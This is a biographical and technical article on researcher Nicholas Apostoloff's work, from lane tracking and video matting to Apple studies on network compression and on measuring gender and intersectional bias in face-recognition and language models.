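# Nicholas Apostoloff: from computer vision to machine learning research at Apple

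## Education, vision research and industry work before Apple

Nicholas Apostoloff is a computer vision and machine learning researcher at Apple who studied engineering at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra and took a doctorate in computer vision at Oxford. Before Apple, Apostoloff also worked on motion capture for films and on robots for farms. The online career profile *Nicholas Apostoloff* on The Org dates the start at Apple to August 2015. ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine learning research, lists eight papers under *Apostoloff, Nicholas*. The earliest, from 2004, presents a method for cutting moving objects out of video, and the most recent work, from 2025, covers measuring the fairness of language models and controlling what generative models produce.

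That recent work uses several technical terms. A generative model produces text, images or other content; the language model behind a chatbot is a familiar example. Such a model is a network of many small units, and a unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Activation steering means changing some of those numbers while the model runs, which changes its output without retraining. Bias, used more narrowly here than in everyday speech, means a systematic difference in a model's behaviour that depends on a person's perceived gender or other group. A model would show bias if it rated the same job application lower under a woman's name.

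### Lane tracking in Canberra

Apostoloff's first degree was a BEng with honours in systems engineering, according to The Org. Apostoloff then did a master's at ANU on a camera system that finds the lane in which a car is travelling, and evidently completed it after starting a doctorate at Oxford. *Vision in and out of Vehicles*, a 2003 magazine article by Fletcher, Apostoloff and colleagues, describes Apostoloff as a doctoral student at Oxford and a former master's student in Canberra, but the master's thesis, *Vision based lane tracking using multiple cues and particle filtering*, is dated 2005. On an undated Oxford home page, Apostoloff also gives 2005 as the year the thesis passed.

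The lane work belonged to ANU's Intelligent Vehicle Project. Alexander Zelinsky, a professor of systems engineering, led the team and was also chief executive of Seeing Machines, whose driver-monitoring cameras the project used. The dblp publication list *Nicholas Apostoloff* has five papers that Apostoloff and Zelinsky wrote together between 2002 and 2004, some with other colleagues. The team's test vehicle was a Toyota Land Cruiser. A pair of movable cameras replaced the rear-view mirror and monitored the road, while a second pair on the dashboard monitored the driver's head and eyes.

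The team observed that no single way of reading a road image works in all traffic conditions, so they combined several in a particle filter, a method that tests a large set of guesses against the evidence. In the lane tracker, each guess, or particle, described the width of the road, the car's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between the car and that line. For every new image, the program shifted the guesses to allow for the expected motion and scattered them slightly at random. It then scored each guess against cues such as the edges of lane markings, the evenness of the road's colour and the range of shapes that real roads take. It dropped guesses with poor scores and made copies of good ones, so the set gathered around the most likely lane. A scheduler gave more computing time to the cues that were proving useful.

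Fletcher and colleagues showed the tracker using four cues to keep following the lane despite shadows, obstacles and misleading lines on the road. Apostoloff and Zelinsky (2003) presented the tracker separately in *Robust vision based lane tracking using multiple cues and particle filtering*, which lists Oxford as Apostoloff's address. Their longer journal paper, *Vision in and out of vehicles* (2004), reported that the tracker made fifteen estimates a second (15 Hz) and combined it with the driver monitoring.

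A driver warning system sensitive enough to catch every hazard gives constant false alarms, but making it less sensitive often leaves it unable to help. The Canberra team proposed tracking where the driver was looking and suppressing warnings about hazards the driver had already noticed. The dashboard cameras measured gaze direction to within about 3 degrees. In the trials, the driver looked more in the direction the road curved, and the car tended to veer in the direction of the driver's gaze. Fletcher and colleagues called these results preliminary, and their plot of gaze against the car's angle covers only about 100 seconds of driving. They were nonetheless using the same idea to build a lane-keeping system, in which the steering wheel would push back as the car neared the edge of its lane, but less strongly if the driver seemed to be preparing to change lanes.

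### Cutting objects out of video at Oxford

At Oxford, Apostoloff switched from research on roads to research on film and video. Apostoloff held a James Fairfax Oxford-Australia scholarship, belonged to Brasenose College and wrote a doctoral thesis on finding, segmenting and matting objects that pass in front of other things. The year of the doctorate is uncertain, because it is described only as recent on an undated home page. The last paper from that period came out in 2006. Andrew Fitzgibbon co-wrote all three doctoral-era papers on the thesis subject, but the home page doesn't name a doctoral supervisor. It lists Andrew Zisserman as the supervisor for Apostoloff's next job, a research assistantship on real-time face tracking and recognition.

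Matting is the task of lifting an object out of a picture so cleanly that an editor can lay it over a new background. Cutting along an outline is not enough, because at the edge of a head of hair, or of anything blurred by motion, a single pixel mixes light from the object with light from whatever lies behind it. The standard model, which Wang and Cohen, in *Image and Video Matting*, trace to Porter and Duff in 1984, treats the observed colour C of each pixel as a blend:

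C = αF + (1 − α)B

Here F is the colour of the foreground object, B is the colour of the background, and α (alpha) is the fraction of the pixel that the object covers, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The alpha values of a whole image make up its matte. Each colour has three values, for red, green and blue, so the equation stands for three equations with seven unknowns, three each for F and B plus α.

Suppose the camera records a pixel at the edge of someone's hair as C = (130, 110, 100). Each row below reproduces that colour exactly, and the last column shows the result when an editor replaces the old background with black.

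| α | Foreground F | Background B | Same pixel over black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (60, 40, 20) | (200, 180, 180) | (30, 20, 10) |
| 0.25 | (40, 20, 10) | (160, 140, 130) | (10, 5, 2.5) |
| 1 | (130, 110, 100) | any colour | (130, 110, 100) |

The first two rows correctly give dark hair. The third leaves a pale fringe around the head, and the pixel alone gives no way to rule it out. If the program had the true colors of the hair, (60, 40, 20), and the wall, (200, 180, 180), it could calculate alpha directly. In the red channel, alpha is (130 − 200) / (60 − 200) = 0.5, and the green and blue channels give the same value. The problem is therefore to estimate F and B well, or to find an independent reason to prefer one alpha over another.

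Matting programs usually relied on an operator to mark each image with a trimap, a rough map of what is certainly foreground, certainly background or unknown. The program then solved only the unknown strip, using colours from either side. This was slow for long videos. Other systems estimated the background automatically, but Apostoloff and Fitzgibbon (2004) pointed out in *Bayesian Video Matting Using Learnt Image Priors* that these systems made no use of consistency across space and time and could not accept an operator's hints. Their paper set out to combine the two approaches.

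The framework was Bayesian, which means that the program looks for the most probable explanation of what the camera saw:

P(F, B, α | C) ∝ P(C | F, B, α) · P(F) · P(B) · P(α)

The first factor on the right is high when the proposed values reproduce the observed colour. The others are priors, which describe how plausible the values are before anyone looks at this pixel. An earlier method, the Bayesian matting of Chuang and colleagues (2001), took its colour priors from nearby pixels but treated P(α) as a constant, making every alpha equally likely. Apostoloff and Fitzgibbon instead learnt a prior for alpha from data. Their main prior described how gradients in the video, meaning changes of colour from one pixel or frame to the next, go together with gradients in the matte. A sudden jump in alpha is believable where the colours also jump, but is probably a mistake in the middle of a smooth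 patch of image. They added a learnt model of the foreground's colours and a prior on alpha itself, which is useful because most pixels in most natural images are entirely foreground or entirely background.

Apostoloff and Fitzgibbon reported that the priors greatly improved automatic matting, and demonstrated the system on several real image sequences. In *Improvements of Bayesian Matting*, Sindeyev, Konushin and Vezhnevets objected that the method has to minimise one large non-linear function over the whole problem, which is probably very slow, and noted that the 2004 paper did not compare running times. They also thought that its edge prior suited hard outlines but would probably oversharpen soft ones such as hair. Their experiments compared other methods, so they did not test either prediction on the 2004 system. The objection about hair is plausible, though, and it matters because hair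 is the kind of material matting is meant to handle.

The next two papers addressed an earlier step, finding where one object hides another. A useful clue is the T-junction. When the edge of a table disappears behind a vase, the table's edge stops at the vase's outline and the two lines form a T. But cluttered pictures are full of Ts with other causes, such as the pattern on a carpet. Apostoloff and Fitzgibbon (2005), in *Learning Spatiotemporal T-Junctions for Occlusion Detection*, looked for the junctions in space and time together.

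Stacking the same horizontal row of pixels from every frame of a video produces an image in which position runs across and time runs down. A mark at pixel 50 on a still wall appears as a vertical line. The front edge of a person walking past, starting at pixel 20 and moving 5 pixels per frame, appears as a slanted line. At frame 6 the person covers the mark, so the vertical line ends at the slanted one, forming a T. A carpet pattern filmed by a still camera produces only parallel vertical lines, because its parts never cover one another. Searching in space-time this way removes many of the false junctions.

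The brightness pattern around a junction is not by itself a reliable sign that the junction is real, so Apostoloff and Fitzgibbon labelled examples by hand and trained a classifier, a relevance vector machine, to recognise real junctions from SIFT descriptors, which summarise the directions of the gradients in a small patch. They then combined the detected junctions with the output of a standard edge finder to find the edges in ordinary frames where one surface hides another. The 2005 paper presented this method as a demonstration of a new kind of occlusion detector. In 2006 the pair followed it with *Automatic Video Segmentation using Spatiotemporal T-Junctions*, which used the same kind of junction to divide a video into separate objects.

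Later researchers cite the 2004 paper mainly as an early attempt to make mattes steady over time. *Attention-guided Temporally Coherent Video Object Matting* (2021) groups it with methods that use the links between frames to prevent flicker, and criticises these methods for relying on local colour distributions. Neural networks have since achieved the goal of matting without a trimap, at least for human subjects. *Robust High Resolution Video Matting With Temporal Guidance* (2022) describes one such system, which processes 4K video at 76 frames a second on a single graphics card.

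### Film studios and farm robots

Apostoloff has no papers listed on dblp between 2006 and 2018, and the record of those years comes from a career profile, a film credit and some patents. The profile, on The Org, is the only source for several jobs. It lists research positions at Microsoft Research Cambridge and the National Aerospace Laboratory, without dates or subjects, and a job as principal engineer at Digital Domain, working on technology for capturing facial performances.

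The work at ImageMovers Digital is better supported. The Org lists Apostoloff as leading research and development on motion capture there, and IMDb credits Apostoloff as "technical development lead" in visual effects on *A Christmas Carol* (2009), the Robert Zemeckis film that the studio made. In an interview for fxguide's *Happy Christmas Mr. Zemeckis*, the film's visual effects supervisor, George Murphy, said the company had to build a studio from nothing while making the film. Murphy's team fitted the actors with head-mounted cameras to record faces separately from bodies and process the two kinds of data separately. The team had two weeks to get from a mock-up to a working prototype. At the peak, 12 or 13 actors performed at once. Murphy did not mention Apostoloff, so how much of this system was Apostoloff's is unknown, but the research post at Oxford had been on face tracking.

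The Org gives Apostoloff the title of chief scientist at Blue River Technology, a Californian start-up that put cameras on farm machinery. Its first product was a robot that scanned lettuce fields and sprayed only the weeds. In June 2015, *The startup behind the lettuce robot has a new 3D crop scanner* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) reported that the company had begun scanning trial plots for corn breeders, who until then had mostly walked the rows with rulers to measure leaves and growth. The scanner had been in development for a year and a half.

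Lee Kamp Redden and Apostoloff are the inventors on a family of Blue River patents that describe a way to get such measurements from pictures. *System and method of virtual plant field modelling* (Redden and Apostoloff, 2020) describes a system that photographs plants where they grow and turns the images into a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points on the plants' surfaces. From the cloud it derives short skeleton segments, the thin centre lines of stems and leaves. It then uses the images to decide which segments are unique plant features (a main stalk would be a natural choice) and grows a full skeleton outward from each. The result is a virtual model of one plant or a whole field, from which a grower could estimate yield, judge how uniform the crop is or decide which plants to thin. Fehrenbacher's article does not connect the scanner to these patents, although the two address much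 the same task.

The patent office granted all three patents after Apostoloff left for Apple. Patent Leaderboard's *Lee Kamp Redden* dates the first to June 2018. The second followed in September 2020, and Redden and Apostoloff received the third in June 2021. The patents help confirm that the farm-robot inventor and the later machine learning researcher are the same person. Patent Leaderboard's *Nicholas E. Apostoloff* lists the 2021 plant patent and one for an "intelligent software agent" under the same inventor. The software patent's co-inventors include a Russell Y. Webb, and dblp lists a Russ Webb among Apostoloff's co-authors on a 2019 paper about digital assistants.

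## Role, collaborators and changing subjects at Apple

The Org, the only source for Apostoloff's title at Apple, lists it as senior machine learning manager. Its undated profile gives a single start date for the job, so it doesn't show whether Apostoloff joined as a manager or became one later. There is no sign of a later title or a departure, and Apostoloff's papers with long-standing Apple colleagues continue to the end of 2025. Apple (2025) announced that Amar Subramanya joined the company in December 2025 as vice president of AI and took charge of its machine learning research.

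The first papers from Apple date from 2018, three years after Apostoloff started there. dblp lists 24 of Apostoloff's works from 2018 through 2025, counting a preprint and its published version as one. Apostoloff is last author of 15 and first author of none. In machine learning, the last author is often a senior person who supervised or supported the project, which would fit a manager's job, but the position doesn't prove who had the idea or led the work.

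### Speech, faces and assistants

The same few names recur in the list. Barry-John Theobald and Katherine Metcalf worked with Apostoloff mostly on speech and on how people interact with machines, while Xavier Suau and Luca Zappella worked mostly on what happens inside neural networks. These groups overlapped. For example, Theobald and Zappella both co-wrote a 2023 paper on audio, and Metcalf later joined Suau and Zappella on a study of language models.

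Apostoloff's research subjects varied up to 2023. In 2018, Metcalf, Theobald and Apostoloff published a paper on how artificial agents (programs that act on their own) can learn to share. In 2019 they and four colleagues published *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants*, on assistants that copy a user's conversational style. Two papers from 2019 and 2020, with Ahmed Hussen Abdelaziz as first author, were about animating talking faces, a subject close to Apostoloff's earlier work on film. Later papers covered predicting punctuation, judging how convincing an animated mouth looks, and training personalised models while keeping users' data private. *Spatial LibriSpeech* (2023) is a dataset for teaching programs about spatial audio, which includes the direction a sound comes from.

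Some of this work led to patents. Besides the three for Blue River, Patent Leaderboard lists eleven under Apostoloff's name, granted between January 2021 and December 2024, although the page's own total for Apple is nine. One from 2023 covers responses that depend on a user's interaction style, and its four other inventors all co-wrote the mirroring paper. Three cover an interactive reading assistant, and another covers estimating blood pressure without a cuff. A patent doesn't show that Apple used the invention in a product, and the grant dates are a poor guide to what Apostoloff was working on at the time because grants often come years after the application.

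### Deciding which filters a network can lose

Image networks are built from layers of filters, small pattern detectors that the network slides across a picture. Each filter responds strongly where its pattern appears. A trained network usually has more filters than it needs, which is a problem on a phone with limited memory. In *Principal Filter Analysis for Guided Network Compression*, Suau, Palakkode and colleagues (2018) proposed removing the filters whose responses duplicate those of others. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff published the final version in 2020 as *Filter Distillation for Network Compression*.

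The method passes a set of images through a trained network and records each filter's strongest response to each image. It then applies principal component analysis, which converts correlated measurements into uncorrelated components and gives each component's share of the total variation. The shares are even if all the filters in a layer respond independently and about equally strongly, but if the responses all rise and fall together, one component accounts for nearly all the variation and the layer could probably work with far fewer filters.

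Suppose a layer has four filters and the shares are 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. In one version of the method, the user chooses how much of the variation to preserve. Preserving 90% takes two components, so the layer keeps two filters, while preserving 95% takes three. The other version needs no setting. It measures how far the shares, λ, are from an even split, u, and compares that with the distance for a layer whose filters all duplicate one another, d:

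fraction of filters kept = 1 − KL(λ, u) / KL(d, u)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. In the example it is 0.44 for the layer and 1.39 for the worst case, so the formula keeps 68% of the four filters, rounded up to three.

Once the number of filters is set, the program chooses which ones to remove. It finds the two filters with the most similar responses and drops whichever of them is also more similar to some third filter. It repeats this until it reaches the target number, and the smaller network is then trained again.

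On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the method shrank the widely used network VGG-16 to about an eighth of its size, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it shrank the network to a third of its size, and accuracy rose by 1.4 points. Suau and colleagues also compared the method with 300 random ways of thinning a smaller network at each size they tested, and it performed nearly as well as the best of them.

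The results were worse for ResNets, a later and leaner design. ResNet-56 lost accuracy at every setting, including about 3 points on CIFAR-100 when it kept 74% of its size. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the version without settings cut ResNet-34 to 35% of its size and lowered its accuracy by 4 points. A rival method cut it to 33% and lowered its accuracy by only 0.35 points. Suau and colleagues acknowledged that the rival method did much better there. They defended their own method largely as more convenient, since it needs at most one setting and no change to how the original network is trained.

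The team also took a network trained on all hundred classes and analysed it using images from only ten or two of them. The recommended network depended on the images, with fewer filters for the two-class tasks. After retraining, these networks were more than four times smaller than the full one and about as accurate on the narrower task.

Later in 2020 Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff posted a paper on expert units, the units in a language model whose activations reliably show whether a given concept is present. Like the compression project, this work involved passing data through a trained network and recording how its parts respond. The compression paper also suggests future work on networks with attention, the family that includes modern language models. It is reasonable to infer that one project grew out of the other, but the compression paper doesn't mention looking for concepts.

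### The first fairness studies

*MorphGAN* (Ruiz, Theobald and colleagues, 2020) is the earliest of Apostoloff's Apple papers with "bias" in its title, and it uses the word in an unusual sense. It tests whether a face recognition network fails when people turn their heads or change expression, and does not compare men with women or one ethnic group with another.

A fair test of this kind needs pictures of the same person that differ in only one respect, and such pictures are hard to collect. MorphGAN makes them from a single photograph. It first fits a three-dimensional model of a head to the photograph, with separate controls for the shape of the face, its expression and the angle of the head. It then changes one control and draws the altered head in plain grey. A generative adversarial network turns the drawing and the original photograph into a realistic picture. In such a network, two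 parts are trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones.

The team trained a recognition network on two video frames of each of 150 people, then tested it on synthetic pictures of the same people. Accuracy fell most when the head was turned sideways, from over 80% to about 46%. Flaws in the synthetic pictures could partly explain this drop, so the team ran a second experiment that tested only on real frames. They trained one network on a few real frames per person and another on the same frames plus synthetic variations. The table compares the two experiments, with the gains in percentage points.

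| What changes | Fall in accuracy on synthetic pictures | Gain from synthetic training pictures, one real frame per person | Gain with three real frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head turn | from over 80% to about 46% | 4.1 | −0.3 |
| Jaw opening | up to 7 points | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Smile | up to 7 points | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Lip pucker | up to 7 points | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| Eyebrows | about 2 points | 0.1 | 1.3 |

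Ruiz and colleagues concluded that the extra pictures helped most with the changes that had caused the most trouble. The eyebrows fit this conclusion, since they caused little trouble and gained almost nothing with one real frame, but head turns caused by far the most trouble and gained less than the jaw, smile or pucker. The benefit nearly disappeared once the network had three real frames of each person, so MorphGAN is most useful when photographs are scarce. A 2022 patent on generating faces with control of pose and expression names Apostoloff, Theobald and Nataniel Ruiz Gutierrez, evidently the paper's first author, as inventors.

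*Fair SA* (Joshi, Suau and colleagues, 2022) introduced comparisons between groups of people into the work. The researchers started from an existing test that gradually damages photographs, for example by blurring them, and records when a face recognition model fails. They extended it to check whether the model fails sooner for some people than for others. They applied nine kinds of damage to about 20,000 pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes such as "male", "young" and "pale skin", and tested four existing models.

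The main task was verification, in which a model decides whether two pictures show the same person. A lenient model accepts more true matches but also more false ones, so the team compared groups at the point where the model accepts 1% of false matches. If it then accepts 90% of true matches for people with pale skin and 94% for everyone else, its bias is −4 points. The area under a curve of bias against the amount of damage summarises the bias for one group and one kind of damage, and an area near zero counts as fair. This measure can hide bias, because a model that favours a group at low exposure and disfavours it at high exposure could also score close to zero.

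OpenFace was the fairest of the four models on undamaged pictures and the least fair on average once the pictures were damaged. VGGFace2 and SeesawFaceNet performed about as well on people with pale skin as on everyone else until the pictures became overexposed, and then did worse on people with pale skin. In a second task, matching a damaged picture to its original, the models performed better on younger people when the pictures were blurred. Joshi and colleagues suggested that blurring removes details of older faces that the models rely on, but did not test this explanation.

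A fairness score needs an accuracy score beside it. FaceNet's bias, for example, fell under heavy motion blur, probably because the model was by then failing on nearly everyone. Across the four models, bias in verification was greatest against people with hats, blond hair or rosy cheeks. Those findings help an engineer looking for weaknesses, but they are of little use for judging discrimination in the ordinary sense.

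Both studies looked for problems in models that already existed. Yan, Seto and Apostoloff (2022), in *FORML*, tried to train a fairer model from the start, by giving some training examples more influence than others. The usual way to do this is to set the weights by a rule, such as counting examples from a small group more heavily. FORML learns a weight for every example during training, using a separate small set of pictures on which it measures fairness. Leaving out a step that rescales the weights to add up to 1, each round has three parts:

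1. Trial update: θ̃ = θ − η₁ ∇θ Σ wᵢLᵢ(θ)
2. New weights: w′ = w − η₂ ∇w F(θ̃)
3. Real update: θ′ = θ − η₂ ∇θ Σ w′ᵢLᵢ(θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, wᵢ for the weight of example i, Lᵢ for the model's error on that example and F for its unfairness on the separate set. The η terms set the size of each step, and ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The program makes a trial update, checks how fair the resulting model is, adjusts the example weights and repeats the update from the same starting point. An example gains weight if learning from it makes the model fairer and loses weight if it makes the model less fair.

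The main measure was the gap between groups in how often the model correctly classifies positive cases. The table gives the gap and accuracy, both in per cent, with standard errors for the gap.

| Dataset | Groups | Gap with equal weights | Gap with FORML | Accuracy, equal weights → FORML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ten classes of object | 8.79 ± 0.14 | 7.97 ± 0.12 | 95.25 → 95.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | a hundred classes | 46.27 ± 0.46 | 45.17 ± 0.35 | 77.80 → 77.51 |
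| CelebA | gender | 24.91 ± 1.67 | 22.32 ± 1.70 | 81.72 → 81.63 |
| MNIST digits with false labels | ten digits | 8.59 ± 0.91 | 6.93 ± 0.79 | 95.24 → 95.90 |

The improvement on CIFAR-10 is small but clear, since it comes from 30 runs with little variation. However, the "groups" there are things like cats and lorries. CelebA is the only test about people, and its result is weaker, because it comes from five runs and the difference of 2.6 points is about as large as its uncertainty. A second measure, the rate of missed positives in the worst-off group, fell more convincingly, from 36.5% to 31.1%. The task is also awkward, because the model had to predict whether a photograph carried the label "Attractive", which is a matter of opinion. Making a model equally good at reproducing opinions about men and women doesn't reduce any bias in those opinions.

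Yan and colleagues also used the weights to clean a dataset. They discarded the 10% of CIFAR-100 training pictures that scored lowest on a combination of weight and error, then trained a new network in the ordinary way on the rest. The gap fell from 46.0 to 43.8 points, and accuracy dropped by about a quarter of a point. Discarding 10% at random made both slightly worse.

### When the subject changed

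The preprints of *Fair SA* and *FORML* both date from February 2022, but Joshi and colleagues had already presented *Fair SA* at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021. Yan and colleagues presented *FORML* at a workshop of the ICML conference in 2022. The interest in fairness therefore goes back at least to 2021, or to 2020 if MorphGAN's broader use of "bias" counts.

For several years this was one subject among many. Papers on speech and audio continued through 2023, for which dblp lists one on lip movements and the one on spatial audio. All eight works it lists for 2024 and 2025 are about bias or controlling what generative models produce. Nivedha Sivakumar, a co-author of *Fair SA*, co-wrote the six about bias or fairness. Papers usually appear some time after the research begins, so the group may have changed direction before 2024. Apostoloff is not known to have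 explained the change publicly.

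## Studies that measure bias in language models

Apostoloff is the last author of five papers from 2024 and 2025 that measure bias in language models, all co-written with Theobald and Zappella. The papers use WinoBias, a set of about 3,160 English sentences that Zhao and colleagues published in 2018, or material modelled on it. Each sentence mentions two occupations and one pronoun, and the model has to work out whom the pronoun refers to, a task called coreference resolution. In a sentence like "The mechanic phoned the secretary and asked her to send the invoice", the pronoun refers to the secretary, whether it is "her" or "him". A model that switches its answer to the mechanic when the pronoun is "him" is following a stereotype. In half of the sentences the grammar determines the answer, and in the other half it allows either answer. WinoBias bases its stereotypes on US labour statistics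 for 40 occupations.

### Whether bias survives prompting

A company can adapt a language model to a task by training it further (fine-tuning) or by writing instructions for it (prompting), which leaves its weights unchanged. In 2022 Steed and colleagues called the idea that biases from the original training reappear in the adapted model the "bias transfer hypothesis". Most studies had found little sign of this, but they mainly examined fine-tuned versions of older models, such as BERT, which fill in blanks in text. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues worried that developers would conclude from this that the original model's fairness hardly matters. They tested the hypothesis on prompted models that write text one word at a time, as chatbots do.

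The team tested each model on WinoBias in two ways. They first had it continue a text and compared the probabilities it gave the two occupations, a measure of what they call intrinsic bias. They then turned the same sentences into multiple-choice questions with "Unknown" as a third option, and asked these either alone or after three worked examples. For each occupation they calculated a selection bias, the rate at which the model picks that occupation when the pronoun is male minus the rate when it is female. If a model picked "nurse" in 50% of the sentences with a male pronoun and 80% of those with a female one, its selection bias for nurses would be −30 points. The model's overall bias is the average absolute value of these figures.

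The last column of the table gives the correlation between the occupation biases before and after prompting, where 1 means the patterns match perfectly.

| Model | Intrinsic bias (%) | Question alone (%) | With three examples (%) | Correlation with intrinsic bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 | 0.98, 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 0.97, 0.95 |
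| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | – | 29.2 | 0.98, 0.98 |

The Mistral row has a deliberate gap because the paper prints identical bias figures for Mistral and Llama 3 8B on the question alone, which looks like a copying error.

The correlations are very high, but they describe the pattern of bias, not its size. If prompting halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. Llama 3 70B lost more than half of its overall bias when the team prompted it, but it still tended to associate the same jobs with men and the same jobs with women.

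Prompts asking for fairness did little to reduce bias. A request to promote gender equality lowered the bias of Llama 3 8B from 27.8% to 25.8%, while a request to embrace misogyny raised it to 32.8%. Even the best fairness prompts left Falcon and Llama 3 70B slightly more biased than the plain question did, unless the prompts included worked examples. The correlation stayed at or above 0.92 throughout.

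In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) extended the work to other groups of people, using a set of questions called BBQ-lite. The correlation was at least 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The evidence for transfer is therefore much weaker for some groups than for gender. The team also tested versions of Mistral and Falcon without instruction tuning (extra training that teaches a model to follow requests) and again found correlations of at least 0.96.

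They then tried a range of published debiasing prompts and one of their own. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Overall bias (%) | Correlation with intrinsic bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Request for gender equality | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Self-debiasing through explanation | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Self-debiasing through a second attempt | 29.6 | 0.97 |
| Instructions followed by self-reflection | 28.5 | 0.96 |
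| Assigned role followed by self-reflection | 28.6 | 0.96 |
| Neutral placeholders first, original words afterwards | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| Reversed stereotypes, worded with "all" | 18.1 | −0.62 |
| Reversed stereotypes, worded with "most" | 9.3 | −0.47 |

Having the model explain or reconsider its answers made the bias slightly worse. The placeholder method worked well here, although it lowered accuracy by about 4.6 points. With the same method, the correlation stayed at 0.88 in Llama 3 70B, 0.93 in Falcon and 0.95 in Mistral. The team's own method puts a false generalisation before the question, for example that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. Where the correlation became negative, the model now tended to go against its original stereotypes. The result is interesting, but the method is an odd remedy because it replaces one set of assumptions with another. The "all" version also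 left Falcon's correlation at 0.87.

Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to debiasing prompts. Their evidence comes from four models and includes an exception, since the placeholder method worked better on Llama 3 8B than on the stronger 70B version. Their main recommendation, to make the original model fairer, is sensible, but the study measures correlation and, as they acknowledge, does not establish that the intrinsic bias causes the later bias. In a small additional experiment, they partly reduced the bias by changing the activity of a few especially biased components inside the network.

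### Counting confidence as well as correctness

Fairness tests usually count answers as right or wrong. Equalised odds, a common measure, compares the rates of true and false positives across groups. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, argued that such measures miss differences in confidence. These differences matter because chatbots often choose their words at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% may pass a test that counts only its most likely answer, and then give the wrong answer in four conversations out of ten.

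Their measure, UCerF, compares a model's behaviour on two versions of the same sentence, A and B, that differ only in the pronoun:

c = (k − 2^H) / (k − 1)

D = c if the answer is right, −c if it is wrong

U = 1 − ½ |D_A − D_B|

k is the number of possible answers, and H is the entropy in bits of the model's probabilities, which measures how evenly the model spreads them across the answers. With two occupations, 2^H rises from 1 when the model is certain to 2 when it is evenly split, so the certainty c falls from 1 to 0. D combines certainty with correctness. The final score is the average of U over all sentences, and a score of 1 counts as perfectly fair.

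The following models are invented. Each has to decide whether "her" or "his" refers to a nurse or a physician, and the correct answer is always the nurse.

| Invented model | Probability of "nurse" with "her" | Probability of "nurse" with "his" | D for "her" | D for "his" | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 95% | 95% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Uneven | 95% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Stereotyped | 95% | 5% | 0.78 | −0.78 | 0.22 |
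| Unsure | 60% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The steady and uneven models both get both pronouns right, so they look equally fair on a test of accuracy. For a probability of 95%, the entropy is 0.286 bits, 2^H is 1.22 and the certainty is 0.78. For 60%, 2^H is 1.96 and the certainty is 0.04. The uneven model scores 1 − ½(0.78 − 0.04) = 0.63. Wang and colleagues found a similar case in Falcon 40B. In a sentence about a physician praising a nurse, the model gave "nurse" 83.0% and "physician" 1.7% when the pronoun was "her", but 38.6% and 37.1% when it was "his". Both answers were correct, and U was 0.55.

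Like the face recognition scores, UCerF has to be read alongside accuracy, as the unsure model shows. On a new and harder dataset, Pythia-1B had the lowest accuracy of ten real models (64.5%) but the best UCerF score. UCerF was more informative about Mistral 7B, which ranked fourth for accuracy and fifth for equalised odds but ninth for UCerF on the WinoBias sentences with a definite answer, because it was often confident when it was wrong.

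The formula has a more serious weakness on sentences with no right answer, where D equals c whichever occupation the model picks. A model that always took "he" to be the doctor and "she" to be the nurse, with equal confidence, would score a perfect 1. Mistral 7B's first place on the ambiguous WinoBias sentences therefore shows that its confidence was similar for both pronouns, but it may still have chosen a different person for each.

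The new dataset, SynthBias, has 31,756 sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote them, and paid annotators checked whether each was truly ambiguous. Wang and colleagues built it partly because many WinoBias sentences labeled ambiguous have a clear meaning. For example, if a mechanic gives a clerk a present because it is "his" birthday, a reader can use common sense to tell that "his" refers to the clerk. Apostoloff's co-authored papers differ on what a model should answer. The prompting studies treat "Unknown" as the right answer to the ambiguous sentences in their worked examples, whereas in the study of combined identities below, the right answer is a particular person.

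*The Confidence Trap* (2026), by researchers outside Apple, also examines confidence in pronoun tests. It measures calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Most of the models tested were worse calibrated for female pronouns, and Gemma-2-9B had by far the largest gap.

### Combined identities

A model might treat women fairly on average but still do badly on a subgroup such as transgender women. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues tested for this in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) by adding descriptions such as "old", "poor" or "Black" to the occupations in WinoBias. They applied 25 descriptions covering ten attributes to the person the pronoun refers to, the other person or both, which produced 245,700 test sentences.

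Confidence here is the probability of the correct occupation minus the probability of the other one, so it runs from 1 for confidently right to −1 for confidently wrong. The team averaged it for each group, such as rich men or poor women, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest averages. On the grammatically clear sentences, Llama 3 70B had a gap of 0.07 between male and female pronouns without any description, but a gap of 0.38 across the four groups defined by gender and wealth. The largest gap, 0.40, was also for wealth, in Mistral 7B. Gaps for age, nationality and religion were below 0.2 in all five models. Pythia-12B had small gaps throughout, but it was also poor at the task.

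The results for individual jobs are easier to interpret. Mistral's average confidence was −0.07 when a female pronoun referred to a mechanic, −0.11 when the sentence described the mechanic as transgender, and −0.24 when it described her as gay. Both descriptions shifted the model further toward the wrong answer in a job where it already did badly with women.

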